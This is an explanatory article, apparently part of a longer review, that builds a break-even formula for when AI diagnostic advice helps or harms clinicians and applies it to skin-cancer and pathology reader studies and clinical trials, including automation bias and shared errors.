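Right advice usually raises readers' accuracy and wrong advice usually lowers it, so the net effect depends on the size of each change and on how often the AI is right. A formula combining these quantities shows why the Stanford pathologists gained so little from an assistant that was right about 84% of the time, and how accurate an AI must be before its advice helps more than it harms.

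### The formula

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. The gain, *G*, is the rise in readers' accuracy on those cases, compared with their unassisted accuracy on the same cases. The loss, *L*, is the fall in their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. The net benefit is the change in accuracy over all cases:

net benefit = aG − (1 − a)L

The gains and losses cancel out at the break-even accuracy:

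break-even accuracy = L / (G + L)

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. On those 80, its advice raises readers' accuracy from 75% to 85%, so G is 0.10 and they make 8 more correct diagnoses. On the other 20, their accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, so L is 0.30 and they make 6 fewer, for a net gain of 2. The break-even AI accuracy is L / (G + L), which is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. If the AI were right on only 70 cases, readers would gain 7 correct diagnoses and lose 9.

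The same formula can also be written as:

net benefit = (G + L) × (a − break-even accuracy)

In the example, G + L is 0.40, so each percentage point of AI accuracy above the break-even value of 75% adds 0.4 points to the readers' accuracy. An AI slightly above break-even therefore helps readers only a little, even if its accuracy sounds high.

### Applying it to the liver cancer readings

The Stanford pathologists were right in 725 of the 741 readings where the assistant's advice was right and in 79 of the 139 where it was wrong. Without the assistant, they were right in 790 of 880 readings, but Kiani and colleagues do not report how those 790 divide between the two groups. The calculation therefore requires an assumption about the pathologists' unassisted accuracy on the cases the assistant got wrong.

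If that accuracy was 80%, they were correct without advice in about 111 of the 139 readings, which leaves 679 correct readings among the other 741, or 91.6%. Right advice raised this to 97.8%, a gain of 6.2 points. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 80% to 56.8%, a loss of 23.2 points. The table shows the same calculation for 70% and 90%.

| Assumed accuracy alone where the AI was wrong | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Diagnoses gained | Diagnoses lost | Break-even accuracy |
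|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.4 points | 13.2 points | 32 | 18 | 75% |
| 80% | 6.2 points | 23.2 points | 46 | 32 | 79% |
| 90% | 8.1 points | 33.2 points | 60 | 46 | 80% |

The assistant's accuracy of 84.2% was only 4 to 9 points above break-even, so the overall gain was small. With the figures in the middle row, an assistant that was right 90% of the time would have raised the pathologists' accuracy by 3.3 points instead of 1.6, and one that was right 75% of the time would have lowered it by 1.1 points.

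In each row, the break-even accuracy is below 84.2% because the pathologists made 14 more correct diagnoses with the assistant than without it, so the lower figure is not separate evidence that the assistant helped. Since that gain could be due to chance, the true break-even accuracy could be above 84.2%.

### Why good readers need a better AI

Readers who are usually right have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. Suppose a reader follows advice that contradicts her own answer a fixed share of the time, *r*, whether the advice is right or wrong. She gains on cases that only the AI got right and loses on cases that only she got right. The difference between the numbers of these two kinds of case is the difference between the AI's accuracy and her own, *h*, so:

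net benefit = r × (a − h)

A reader who always follows the AI benefits only if it is more accurate than she is. The Stanford assistant was less accurate than the pathologists were alone, so always following it would have lowered their accuracy. They avoided this by following it selectively. By the estimates given earlier for that experiment, right advice led them to correct about three-quarters of their mistakes, while wrong advice led them to abandon about 30% of their right answers.

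The AI accuracy needed to break even was lower for readers who were less accurate alone. It was roughly 62% for the German dermatologists in the 2020 study, who were right on 65.0% of images alone. It was 53% for the physicians who received a language model's answers with citations, because right advice raised their accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 18. Both AIs were right more than 80% of the time, well above break-even, and both groups improved much more than the Stanford pathologists.

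The figures from Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues give a break-even AI accuracy of at most about 53% for recognising throat carcinomas. The pathologists in that study recognised 82.7% of carcinomas without AI, so they had less room to improve than the dermatologists, but they abandoned few correct answers when the AI was wrong.

Calculating the break-even accuracy, above which an AI's advice helps more than it hurts, requires separate results for right and wrong advice. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that clinicians in the PanDerm experiment with pigmented lesions improved from 69% to 80% with an AI that was right 81% of the time. That 11-point improvement could come from a gain of 15 points with right advice and a loss of 6 with wrong advice, for a break-even accuracy of 29%, or from a gain of 20 and a loss of 27, for a break-even accuracy of 57%.

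### A rough figure for Vienna

In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, readers' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with unaltered advice and fell by 6.3 with falsified advice. The 9.5 points are not G, because they are net of the classifier's own mistakes. If the classifier was right on 77.7% of images and its mistakes did as much harm as falsified advice, then:

9.5 = 0.777 × G − 0.223 × 6.3

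This gives a G of about 14 points and a break-even accuracy of 6.3 / 20.3, or 31%. A software fault would have to falsify the advice on about 60% of images to cancel the benefit.

This calculation is only rough. Medians do not combine the way averages do, since the reader with the median gain need not be the one with the median loss. Falsified errors are also a poor guide to how much genuine errors lower accuracy. If genuine errors lowered it by 20 points instead, the break-even accuracy would be about 53%. Readers would also respond differently to an AI that was wrong on most images, since many would notice and stop following it.

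### The experiments side by side

The table gives each experiment's main result and the readings used, either by the researchers or in the calculations above, to work out the effect of wrong advice.

| Experiment | AI accuracy | Kind of error | Overall change with AI | Effect of wrong advice | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or nevus, 12 German dermatologists | 81.9% | Genuine | +8.6 points | 39% of right answers given up | Readings with the reader right and the AI wrong |
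| Seven skin diagnoses, Tschandl and colleagues | 77.7% before falsification | Falsified | +9.5 points (median, unaltered advice) | −6.3 points (median) | Each reader's images with falsified advice |
| Two liver cancers, Kiani and colleagues | 84.2% | Genuine | +1.6 points | Odds ratio 0.253 | 278 readings, half of them assisted, where the AI was wrong |
| Throat carcinoma, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 84.6% of carcinomas recognised | Genuine | +6.1 points in carcinomas recognised | 5 induced errors (10%) | 48 assisted readings with wrong advice |
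| Tumour cell percentage, Rosbach and colleagues | No single figure | Genuine | Average error 2.4 points smaller | 38 induced errors (7%) | All 560 assisted readings |
| Melanoma or nevus, 116 clinicians in the first Heidelberg study | 81% | Genuine | +6.1 points (diagnosis only) | 63.0% agreement with the AI | All readings with wrong advice |
| 46 skin diseases, dermatologists in the experiment by Groh and colleagues | 47% | Genuine, some with a random disease | +9 points | −1.2 points | All readings with a wrong suggestion |
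| Exam questions with a language model and citations | 87.5% | Genuine | +11.8 points | 35% of right answers given up | Readings with the physician right and the AI wrong |

The 39% and the 35% are both percentages of the readings in which the reader had a right answer to give up. The Stanford estimate of about 30% and the lower limit of 15% for the throat pathologists can be grouped with them, although both are less certain. The denominators of the 7% from Rosbach and colleagues and the 63.0% from Heidelberg also include readings in which the reader had no right answer to give up.

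Falls in percentage points are also hard to compare, because some readers, such as the dermatologists in the experiment by Groh and colleagues, started with low accuracy that could not fall far. Odds ratios are a different measure, so a ratio of 0.253 does not mean that three-quarters of right answers became wrong.

The table gives the throat AI's accuracy only for carcinomas. Across all four grades, the AI was right on about 64% of slides. This figure is calculated from the published accuracies for each grade, which count each misgraded slide as an error twice, once for its true grade and once for the grade the AI chose. The pathologists were also right on about 64% of slides alone, and on 69% with the AI's help.

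### Gains and losses that change with trust

G and L both depend on how the AI presents its advice, although the formula treats them as fixed. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a written explanation increased lay people's G from 8.6 to 13.4 points and their L from 14.6 to 21.1. The break-even accuracy hardly changed, falling from 63% to 61%.

The explanation mainly increased both the gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice. By these figures, an AI that is right 80% of the time would raise accuracy by 4.0 points without the explanation and 6.5 with it. An AI that is right only half the time would lower accuracy by 3.0 points without the explanation and 3.9 with it. This suggests that people followed the AI more often without becoming better at judging its advice. The MIT IMES summary likewise attributes the non-experts' improvement largely to deference to the AI.

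The experiment by Groh and colleagues with two AI systems showed that trust also depends on the AI's record, so a better AI can increase L while making fewer mistakes.

Suppose the gain from right advice (G) is 10 points, the loss from wrong advice (L) is 20, and the AI's accuracy improves from 80% to 90%. If readers' behaviour stayed the same, the net benefit would rise from 4 points to 7. If they learned to trust the AI more, so that G rose to 12 and L to 40, the net benefit would be 6.8 points, almost the same as 7, but the break-even accuracy would rise from 67% to 77%. If the AI then moved to a clinic where it was right on only 75% of cases, readers with the old level of trust would still gain 2.5 points, while those with more trust would lose 1.

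Such falls in accuracy are realistic. HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* describes a comparison of 652 physicians and three AI models on 1,117 skin lesion cases representing everyday practice. An older network was right on 56.7% of cases, a newer foundation model on 72.2% and expert dermatologists on 74.2%. Physicians overall averaged 65.9%, according to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026).

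By the formula for an indiscriminate reader, a physician of average accuracy who followed half of all contradictory advice would lose 4.6 points with the older network and gain 3.2 with the newer model. An expert who did the same would lose one point even with the newer model. Real physicians are usually more selective, so they should do better than these estimates.

### Mistakes that readers and the AI share

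The loss from wrong advice also depends on how often readers would be right on their own when the AI is wrong. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to classify dermoscopic images and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If each network's mistakes had fallen on images at random, there would have been no more than about three.

Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 control images that all five networks had classified correctly, without seeing any AI advice. Excluding images with no majority diagnosis, their majority diagnosis was right on 29.6% of the difficult images (45 of 152) and 66.2% of the controls (49 of 74). In the difficult group, they recognised none of the 14 basal cell carcinomas and 53% of the melanomas, compared with nine of ten melanomas in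 the control group. They also agreed with one another less often on the difficult images.

The mix of diagnoses does not explain the gap. If every diagnosis were weighted equally, the dermatologists' accuracy would be about 23% on the difficult images and 66% on the controls. Wrong reference diagnoses are also unlikely to explain it, since pathology had confirmed the diagnoses for nearly all the difficult images whose source the researchers could trace. Cino and colleagues name image quality as a main cause, but they had already excluded the images the dermatologists flagged as poor, so most of the gap must have other causes.

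The comparison exaggerates how closely an ordinary AI's mistakes match those of its readers, because images that five networks all misclassify are harder than images that a single network misclassifies, and the controls were easier than average. In the German experiment of 2020, the dermatologists working alone were right on about 59% of the images the AI got wrong and 68% of those it got right. The gap was larger for the exam questions, where the figures were 52% and 73%.

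The net benefit of AI advice depends partly on how many mistakes the reader and the AI share. In an invented example, a reader working alone is right on 70 of 100 cases, and the AI is right on 80. With the AI's advice, she corrects half of her mistakes on the cases it gets right and gives up 30% of her right answers on the cases it gets wrong.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
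| Reader right alone, of 80 cases the AI gets right | 56 | 64 |
| Reader right alone, of 20 cases the AI gets wrong | 14 | 6 |
| Corrections | 12 | 8 |
| Induced errors | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Net benefit | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Break-even accuracy | 58% | 47% |
| Cases neither gets right alone | 6 | 14 |

When readers and the AI make the same mistakes, the AI induces fewer errors because readers have fewer right answers to give up. These shared mistakes also lead to fewer corrections and leave more cases that neither the reader nor the AI can diagnose. A small number of induced errors may therefore mean only that readers were already wrong where the AI was.

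Readers do worse on the images an AI gets wrong even if they never see its advice. So when an experiment compares readers' accuracy after right and wrong advice but includes no unassisted readings, the difference may reflect the difficulty of the images instead of the AI's influence. Cino and colleagues point this out about an earlier study, and it also applies to the mammography experiment described above.

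### When accuracy and harm both rise

The formula counts every mistake equally, but a missed melanoma usually does much more harm than an unneeded biopsy. If *k* is the number of unneeded biopsies that do as much harm as one missed melanoma, then:

harm = k × missed melanomas + unneeded biopsies

Suppose a dermatologist examines 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. Alone, she recognises 90% of the melanomas and 80% of the harmless lesions. The AI has a higher threshold for diagnosing melanoma than she does. With its advice, she recognises 80% of the melanomas and 90% of the harmless lesions.

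| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 10 | 20 |
| Unneeded biopsies | 180 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 89% |
| Harm if k = 20 | 380 | 490 |

The AI's advice raises the dermatologist's accuracy by 8 points. It spares her patients 90 unneeded biopsies but leads her to miss ten more melanomas, so it is worthwhile only if a missed melanoma is no worse than nine unneeded biopsies. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 unneeded biopsies, the advice increases total harm.

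This could happen with a real AI. In the comparison Dermatology Times describes, clinicians accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, while PanDerm recognised 94% of benign lesions. Its balanced accuracy of 82% implies that it recognised only about 70% of malignant ones. A clinician who followed such a model closely might spare patients many biopsies but miss more cancers.

In the first Heidelberg study, clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis chose to remove more melanomas but also more nevi. Among 1,000 lesions, 100 of them melanomas, the same changes in removal rates would mean removing about 16 more melanomas and 79 more harmless nevi. Clinicians would make fewer right decisions overall, but patients would be better off if missing a melanoma is worse than about five unneeded removals.

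The Vienna readers behaved as if a missed cancer mattered more than a false alarm. If missing a cancer does *k* times as much harm as removing a benign lesion, then for a lesion with probability *p* of being malignant, the expected harm is *p* × *k* from leaving it and 1 − *p* from removing it. The two are equal when *k* = (1 − *p*) / *p*. The readers' average cutoff for malignancy was below 25%, which corresponds to a *k* of more than 3. Tschandl and colleagues used a 17% cutoff to flag patients, which corresponds to a *k* of about 5.

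These values are weak evidence of how much a missed melanoma should count, because the readers were choosing diagnoses in a game and nobody asked them to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. A low cutoff also suited this classifier even when both kinds of mistake counted equally, since Tschandl and colleagues found that the cutoff that then best separated malignant from benign lesions was closer to the readers' cutoff than to 50%.

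### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues designed the "hybrid confirmation tree" so that readers never see the AI's answer and therefore cannot follow it when it is wrong. If the first reader and the AI disagree, a second reader, who also does not see the AI's answer, settles the disagreement.

If all three make unrelated mistakes and both people have accuracy *h*, the accuracy of the procedure is:

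accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, and the other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is 56% + 9.8% + 16.8% = 82.6%, which is better than the AI alone. But people and AI share many mistakes. If the second person overrules a wrong AI only 47% of the time, as in the real data, instead of 70%, the total falls to 79.4%, slightly below the AI alone.

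The ten datasets contain over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Two concern skin cancer and two growths seen during colonoscopy. The others cover online reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and the prediction of rearrests. Berger and colleagues simulated the new procedure by pairing the unassisted answers that people had already given, then compared the result with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice.

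Across all the datasets, the procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the advice (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). For clinicians in the first Heidelberg study, the advantage was 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.7). In the other skin cancer dataset, with 20 dermatologists and 24 images, it was 4.7 points, but the interval ran from −3.3 to 12.1. The procedure also found more true positives in all ten datasets, which is encouraging where missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

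Even when advice came with explanations, the procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two, and worse in three. Those three all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51.1% of the time on that task, so a second person's judgment was little better than chance.

The break-even formula also applies to the choice between this procedure and ordinary advice. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong, so it is more accurate overall only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. Where one kind of AI mistake is especially dangerous, a hospital might prefer ordinary advice even if it is less accurate overall.

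The extra accuracy also required an average of 1.33 and 1.35 people per case on the two skin cancer datasets, compared with one for ordinary advice. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same human time, for example by asking for a second opinion whenever a reader overrules the AI's advice.

The results also depended on the second person's accuracy. When the second person was from the least accurate third, the procedure did worse than ordinary advice by 1.0 to 3.3 points, depending on the first person's skill. With a second person from the most accurate third, it did better by 5.6 to 17 points. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving senior doctors for the disagreements. The size of these differences is uncertain because the researchers ranked people by the same unassisted answers they used in the simulation. In the Heidelberg study, with about 14 different images per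 clinician, some of the "most accurate" clinicians must have been lucky, and the simulation reused their lucky answers.

In a clinic, unlike in the simulation, the second person would also know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, and might take more care or become more hesitant. All the datasets had only two possible answers, so the second person's answer always settled the disagreement. With seven possible skin diagnoses, the two people and the AI could give three different answers, and the procedure would need another rule to choose among them. A second specialist may also be unavailable when a surgeon is waiting for a diagnosis during an operation.

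## Pooled results and evidence from clinics

Most experiments report only the net effect of AI advice. Reviews that combine them can therefore estimate the average benefit, but not how many right answers clinicians gave up because the AI was wrong. Studies in clinics could show whether clinicians also do this with real patients, but few have measured it.

### Skin cancer studies combined

Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, reviewed 12 studies with 67,700 diagnoses of possible skin cancer and pooled the ten with usable counts. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1%. Their specificity, the share of harmless lesions they recognised as harmless, rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. Clinicians with less training in dermatology gained more:

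| Group | Studies | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 7 | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 6 | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other clinicians and medical students | 4 | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

The last group, which included general practitioners and nurse practitioners, did about as well with AI as dermatologists did without it. All these estimates are fairly rough, because the studies used very different AIs, images and readers.

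An average like this can occur with very different amounts of harm. In an invented example, an AI recognises 85 of 100 cancers, and clinicians working alone recognise 75. The table compares clinicians who follow the AI cautiously with those who follow it closely.

| Cancers recognised | Alone | With AI, cautious | With AI, trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 85 the AI recognises | 65 | 73 | 79 |
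| Of the 15 the AI misses | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All 100 | 75 | 81 | 81 |

Sensitivity rises from 75% to 81% for both cautious and trusting clinicians, but wrong advice makes the cautious ones miss two cancers they would have caught alone and the trusting ones eight. By the break-even formula, the cautious clinicians would benefit from any AI that recognised more than 59% of cancers, while the trusting ones would need one that recognised more than 76%. A hospital that buys a weaker AI than those in the pooled studies can't tell from the average whether its clinicians are cautious or trusting.

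Krakowski and colleagues found only two studies that reported worse performance after wrong advice, the Vienna experiment and a Korean trial. The harm was probably more widespread, since this counts only what researchers chose to report. For example, the ten pooled studies also include the 2020 experiment with 12 German dermatologists, and its published counts show errors caused by wrong advice too.

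Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, reviewed 37 earlier reviews, three of which covered AI assistance. Most of the evidence on assistance comes from experiments. Sollis and colleagues concluded that all of it came from curated images in experimental settings, but one of the three reviews, by Krakowski and colleagues, includes four studies in clinics, three of them in the pooled results. Sollis and colleagues also report a less favourable result for generalists, whose sensitivity rose from 64.6% to 92.5% with AI while their specificity fell by 6.3%, so they raised more false alarms.

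### Trainees examining patients in South Korea

Two of the clinic studies give some idea of how often wrong advice misleads doctors examining patients in person. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms*, Han and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 576 cases of suspected skin cancer to examination with or without AI. The examining doctors, four dermatology residents and four trainees from outside dermatology, were right in 53.9% of cases with the AI and 43.8% without it.

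The whole improvement came from the trainees from outside dermatology, who were right in 54.7% of cases with the AI and 30.7% without it. The totals imply that the residents were right in about 53% of cases with the AI and 57% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When all three of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the trainees' accuracy dropped by 12.2%, so the harm from wrong advice also occurs outside online experiments. The figure excludes cases in which the AI listed the right diagnosis second or third and a trainee followed the wrong one listed first.

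In the other Korean study, *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022), dermatology trainees and interns took each patient's history, examined and photographed the lesion, and recorded a diagnosis. In 144 cases, they then saw the AI's three most likely diagnoses and a malignancy score, and could revise their answer. They diagnosed 67 of these cases correctly (46.5%) before seeing the AI's results and 84 (58.3%) afterward.

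The trainees changed 41 leading diagnoses, 29 to a correct one and 12 to a wrong one. All 12 must have been correct before, since the net gain was 17. The count includes no changes from one wrong diagnosis to another, perhaps because the researchers left them out. The paper doesn't report what the AI had suggested in the 12 cases. If it was wrong in all of them, the trainees abandoned at least 18% of the correct diagnoses that it contradicted, since it could have contradicted at most 67. The true share would be higher, because the AI must have agreed with many of those 67.

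This study also had a control group, which most reader studies lack. In another 141 cases, trainees looked at the photographs again without AI before giving a final answer, and their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.8%. A second look may therefore account for about half of the improvement in the AI group. The final accuracy of the two groups did not differ significantly, and doctors and cancers were unevenly distributed between them.

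The AI made the trainees more accurate but did not help them recognise cancer. Judging by their leading diagnoses, they identified 18 of 23 malignant lesions before seeing the advice and 17 afterwards, while the number of benign lesions they identified rose from 107 to 114 of 121. A difference of one cancer is too small to show harm, but it fits the AI's own tendency to miss cancers. The AI's leading diagnosis was malignant for only 12 of the 23, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the many benign images in its training data. Its malignancy score rated 22 of the 23 as medium or high risk, so doctors who relied on the score would have been warned about more cancers than those who relied on the leading diagnosis.

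### Dermatologists and suspected melanomas

The evidence from clinics is more limited for dermatologists. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that collected diagnoses from dermatologists or AI as patients came in. Of the 11 eligible studies, only one gave usable figures for dermatologists assisted by AI. Another tested assisted dermatologists but reported only a summary score that the researchers could not pool. The rest measured dermatologists alone, AI alone or both separately, and dermatologists and AI performed similarly on average.

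*Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (Winkler, Blum and colleagues, 2023) contains the only usable result. During skin cancer screening, 22 dermatologists identified 228 suspicious moles, 38 of which proved to be melanomas. They rated each mole, received a malignancy score from a commercial AI and could then revise their rating. Their sensitivity rose from 84.2% to 100% and their specificity from 72.1% to 83.7%. The number of harmless moles they decided to remove fell from 104 to 84.

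Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues give the assisted sensitivity as 91.9%, but this looks like a mistake. That figure is the average of 100% and 83.7%. Both papers report an overall accuracy of 86.4%, which is only possible if the dermatologists recognised all 38 melanomas, a sensitivity of 100%.

The AI alone had a sensitivity of 81.6% and missed seven melanomas. The dermatologists finished with the right answer on all seven, so wrong advice caused no missed melanomas in this study. This is encouraging, but seven cases are few. If doctors gave up 30% of their right answers after wrong advice, they would still have about an 8% chance of keeping all seven, and a higher chance of giving up none if they had started with fewer than seven right. For the harmless moles, the published results don't separate corrections from induced errors. Because the AI assessed only moles that a dermatologist already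 found suspicious, the results can't include melanomas that the dermatologists overlooked.

### An AI in a British referral service

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,230 lesions that an AI called DERM assessed in its first three months at a hospital trust in north-west England. General practitioners had referred the patients for suspected skin cancer. Most of the results concern the AI's own performance.

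Among 353 lesions with a biopsy result, the AI system DERM recognised 95.3% of cancers, while dermatologists gave cancer as their leading diagnosis for 88.5%. But DERM correctly classified only 21% of the harmless lesions as harmless, compared with 61% for dermatologists. All these lesions looked suspicious enough to biopsy, so DERM's specificity among all referrals would have been higher. In the 318 biopsied cases that went straight from the AI to a clinic appointment, DERM gave the exact diagnosis 28.6% of the time and dermatologists 61.6%. DERM's figure is low partly because its developers set it to report a possible cancer even when a harmless lesion is more likely.

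The study doesn't measure how DERM affected dermatologists, because they all had its diagnosis in the patient's record, with no comparison group. They did not simply copy that diagnosis. The AI was right in 91 of the 318 cases and the dermatologists in 196, so they must have been right in at least 105 of the 227 cases (46%) where the AI was wrong. Nobody knows how many of those they would have got right without its advice. Earnshaw and colleagues raise automation bias as a concern and suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign". In Vienna, showing readers a malignancy probability did not help them name the disease.

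Remote dermatologists also checked 311 lesions for which the AI had suggested a diagnosis. They sent 80 of these patients to a clinic, where doctors found four cancers that the AI had called benign. In these four cases, a clinician rejected wrong advice. If the remote dermatologists missed any cancers because they accepted the AI's opinion, those cancers would be among the 231 lesions they discharged, for which the study has no biopsy results.

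An AI's performance in one clinic is also a poor predictor of its performance in another. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* tested a commercial classifier on 373 moles and melanomas in two Australian skin cancer clinics. The classifier correctly classified 63.2% of the melanomas and 53.9% of the other lesions, or about 57% of all lesions. This accuracy is below the estimated break-even point for the Stanford pathologists, though other groups of readers might still have benefited from the classifier.

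### Pathologists in daily practice

Prospective studies of pathologists have mostly tested whether AI saves time and money. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the Dutch CONFIDENT-B trial, which included 190 sets of sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that breast cancer usually reaches. Pathologists in Utrecht alternated every two weeks between reading with and without an AI that outlined suspicious cells. When they saw no cancer on the ordinary slides, the laboratory added a stain that makes tumour cells easier to find.

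The main outcome was how often pathologists needed this stain to find a metastasis, which was 10 of 25 metastases with the AI and 15 of 34 without it. The difference was small and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the size of the metastases. They estimated the saving at about €3,000. Pathologists also worked faster with the AI in a small number of timed readings.

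Before staining, pathologists in the trial recognised 60.0% of metastases with the AI and 55.9% without it. The trial could not identify errors induced by the AI, because a pathologist read each case only once, either with the AI or without it. It also could not detect false diagnoses of metastasis, because nobody ordered a confirming stain after a pathologist had reported a metastasis.

The counts do show some under-reliance. The AI had outlined at least three of the ten metastases that assisted pathologists missed on the ordinary slides. One of these was large enough to affect treatment, but the AI had marked it in the colours for low and intermediate suspicion. Pathologists had about seven low-suspicion outlines to check per slide on average, and nearly all were false alarms.

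*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial, CONFIDENT-P, with prostate biopsies from 82 patients. It reports stain use, costs, confidence and time, but not errors induced by the AI. The AI roughly halved the use of stains per detected cancer, partly because the trial's rules gave unassisted pathologists the stains from the start, while assisted pathologists ordered them only as needed. The AI did not save a significant amount of time. Pathologists felt confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with the AI, compared with 56% without it, but this is reassuring only if they were also right more often.

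Two other studies recorded how pathologists changed their diagnoses. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), three Dutch specialists graded prostate biopsies alone and then with AI. The grade differed in 30 of 182 samples with tumour, and 11 of those changes crossed the boundary between the two lowest grades, which can affect whether a patient needs treatment. The researchers used the unassisted grade as the reference, so the results can't be used to separate corrections from induced errors.

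The British Articulate Pro study, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, covered 1,613 cases at three hospital sites. In one phase, pathologists made their own diagnosis before consulting the AI, as in a sequential reader study. The AI prompted them to change the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients, and five of those changes could have affected treatment. These counts do not show how many of the changes were correct.

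That phase also shows why such data are scarce. Articulate Pro required detailed records and a formal process for settling differences, and one of the three sites stopped after 11 cases because this took too long.

### How practice could change the harm

Cancer is much rarer in most clinics than in reader studies, where it often makes up half of the cases. If 500 of 1,000 lesions were melanomas, an AI that recognises 90% of melanomas and 80% of harmless lesions would miss 50 melanomas and raise 100 false alarms. If only 20 were melanomas, it would miss two and raise 196 false alarms. In clinics, wrong advice would therefore cause fewer missed cancers and more unneeded biopsies. But each miss may be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen the label "benign" prove right hundreds of times has little reason to question it.

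None of the clinic studies described here compared induced errors at different cancer rates. Nine of the 11 studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found included only lesions that already looked suspicious or belonged to certain types, and 18% of the lesions in the study by Kim and colleagues were malignant. Evidence is scarce even on the AI's own accuracy. One of the reviews that Sollis and colleagues summarise covered 272 studies and found only two with cancer rates similar to those in primary care.

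A patient's history should reduce the harm, because it gives the doctor evidence that the AI may not have. A mole that has doubled in size in three months is suspicious even if the AI calls it benign. Touch also helps, since a doctor can feel whether a lesion is hard or tender. The trainees in the study by Kim and colleagues had both kinds of information and still abandoned 12 correct diagnoses, so even both together do not fully protect against the harm. How much they help is unknown, because nobody in that study judged the same lesions from photographs alone.

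Further tests should also reduce the harm, especially when the AI wrongly suggests melanoma, because the doctor will probably order a biopsy and the pathologist will find that the lesion was harmless. Tests help less when the AI wrongly suggests a harmless mole, because a doctor who agrees won't order the biopsy that would reveal the mistake.

In pathology, AI may also reduce the number of tests. CONFIDENT-B kept the extra stain for every case that looked negative, which revealed the ten metastases that assisted pathologists had missed. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues now propose limiting the stain to patients who had drug treatment before surgery, because the AI overlooked only one metastasis large enough to matter among the other patients. This would save much more money, but if the AI misled a pathologist about a patient who didn't get the stain, the laboratory would probably never find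 out. In Articulate Pro, too, pathologists ordered extra stains for fewer cases at all three sites. The studies count the stains saved but not the induced errors that those stains would have exposed.

Colleagues probably reduce the harm as well, if they form their own opinion. The best measurement comes from breast screening, where two readers normally check each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. In dermatology, the remote reviewers in the British referral service caught four cancers, but there is no comparable figure for how many they missed.

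Legal responsibility could make doctors either more or less likely to follow an incorrect AI classification. If a doctor overrules an AI's warning of cancer and is wrong, there is a record that she ignored it, so she may order a biopsy that she thinks is unnecessary. If she remains responsible for a cancer that the AI called benign, she also has a reason to check that label carefully. Liability would then reduce missed cancers and increase false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer* describes the extent of pathologists' responsibility when they use AI as unresolved. None of the clinic studies tested how liability affects doctors' answers.

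Doctors who use an AI for months can learn where it fails, which should reduce the harm, but they hear about some errors more reliably than others. The pathologist tells a dermatologist when a mole that the AI called melanoma was harmless, but if the AI called a melanoma benign, she may hear nothing for a year, or the patient may go to another doctor. She could therefore become more sceptical of the AI's melanoma classifications and more trusting of its benign ones, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

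Nobody has yet followed the same clinicians for long enough to measure such a shift. Sollis and colleagues, whose search ended in November 2024, found no review that identified a study of performance after an AI had entered routine use. Earnshaw and colleagues have since provided such a study, but it covers only three months and does not track how dermatologists' responses to the AI changed.
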